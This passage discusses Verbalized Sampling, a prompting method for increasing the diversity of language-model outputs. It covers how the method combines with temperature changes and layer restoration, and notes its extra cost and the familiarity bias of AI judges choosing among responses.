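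Verbalized Sampling combines well with other methods. Zhang and colleagues obtained further gains by also changing the sampling temperature, and *Not All Layers Need Tuning* reports that restoring base-model layers still increased diversity when every model received the Verbalized Sampling prompt. But generating five responses takes more time and computation than generating one, and a person or an AI judge still has to choose among them. If an AI judge with a familiarity bias chooses which of five equally good jokes to show the user, it may well pick the most familiar one.
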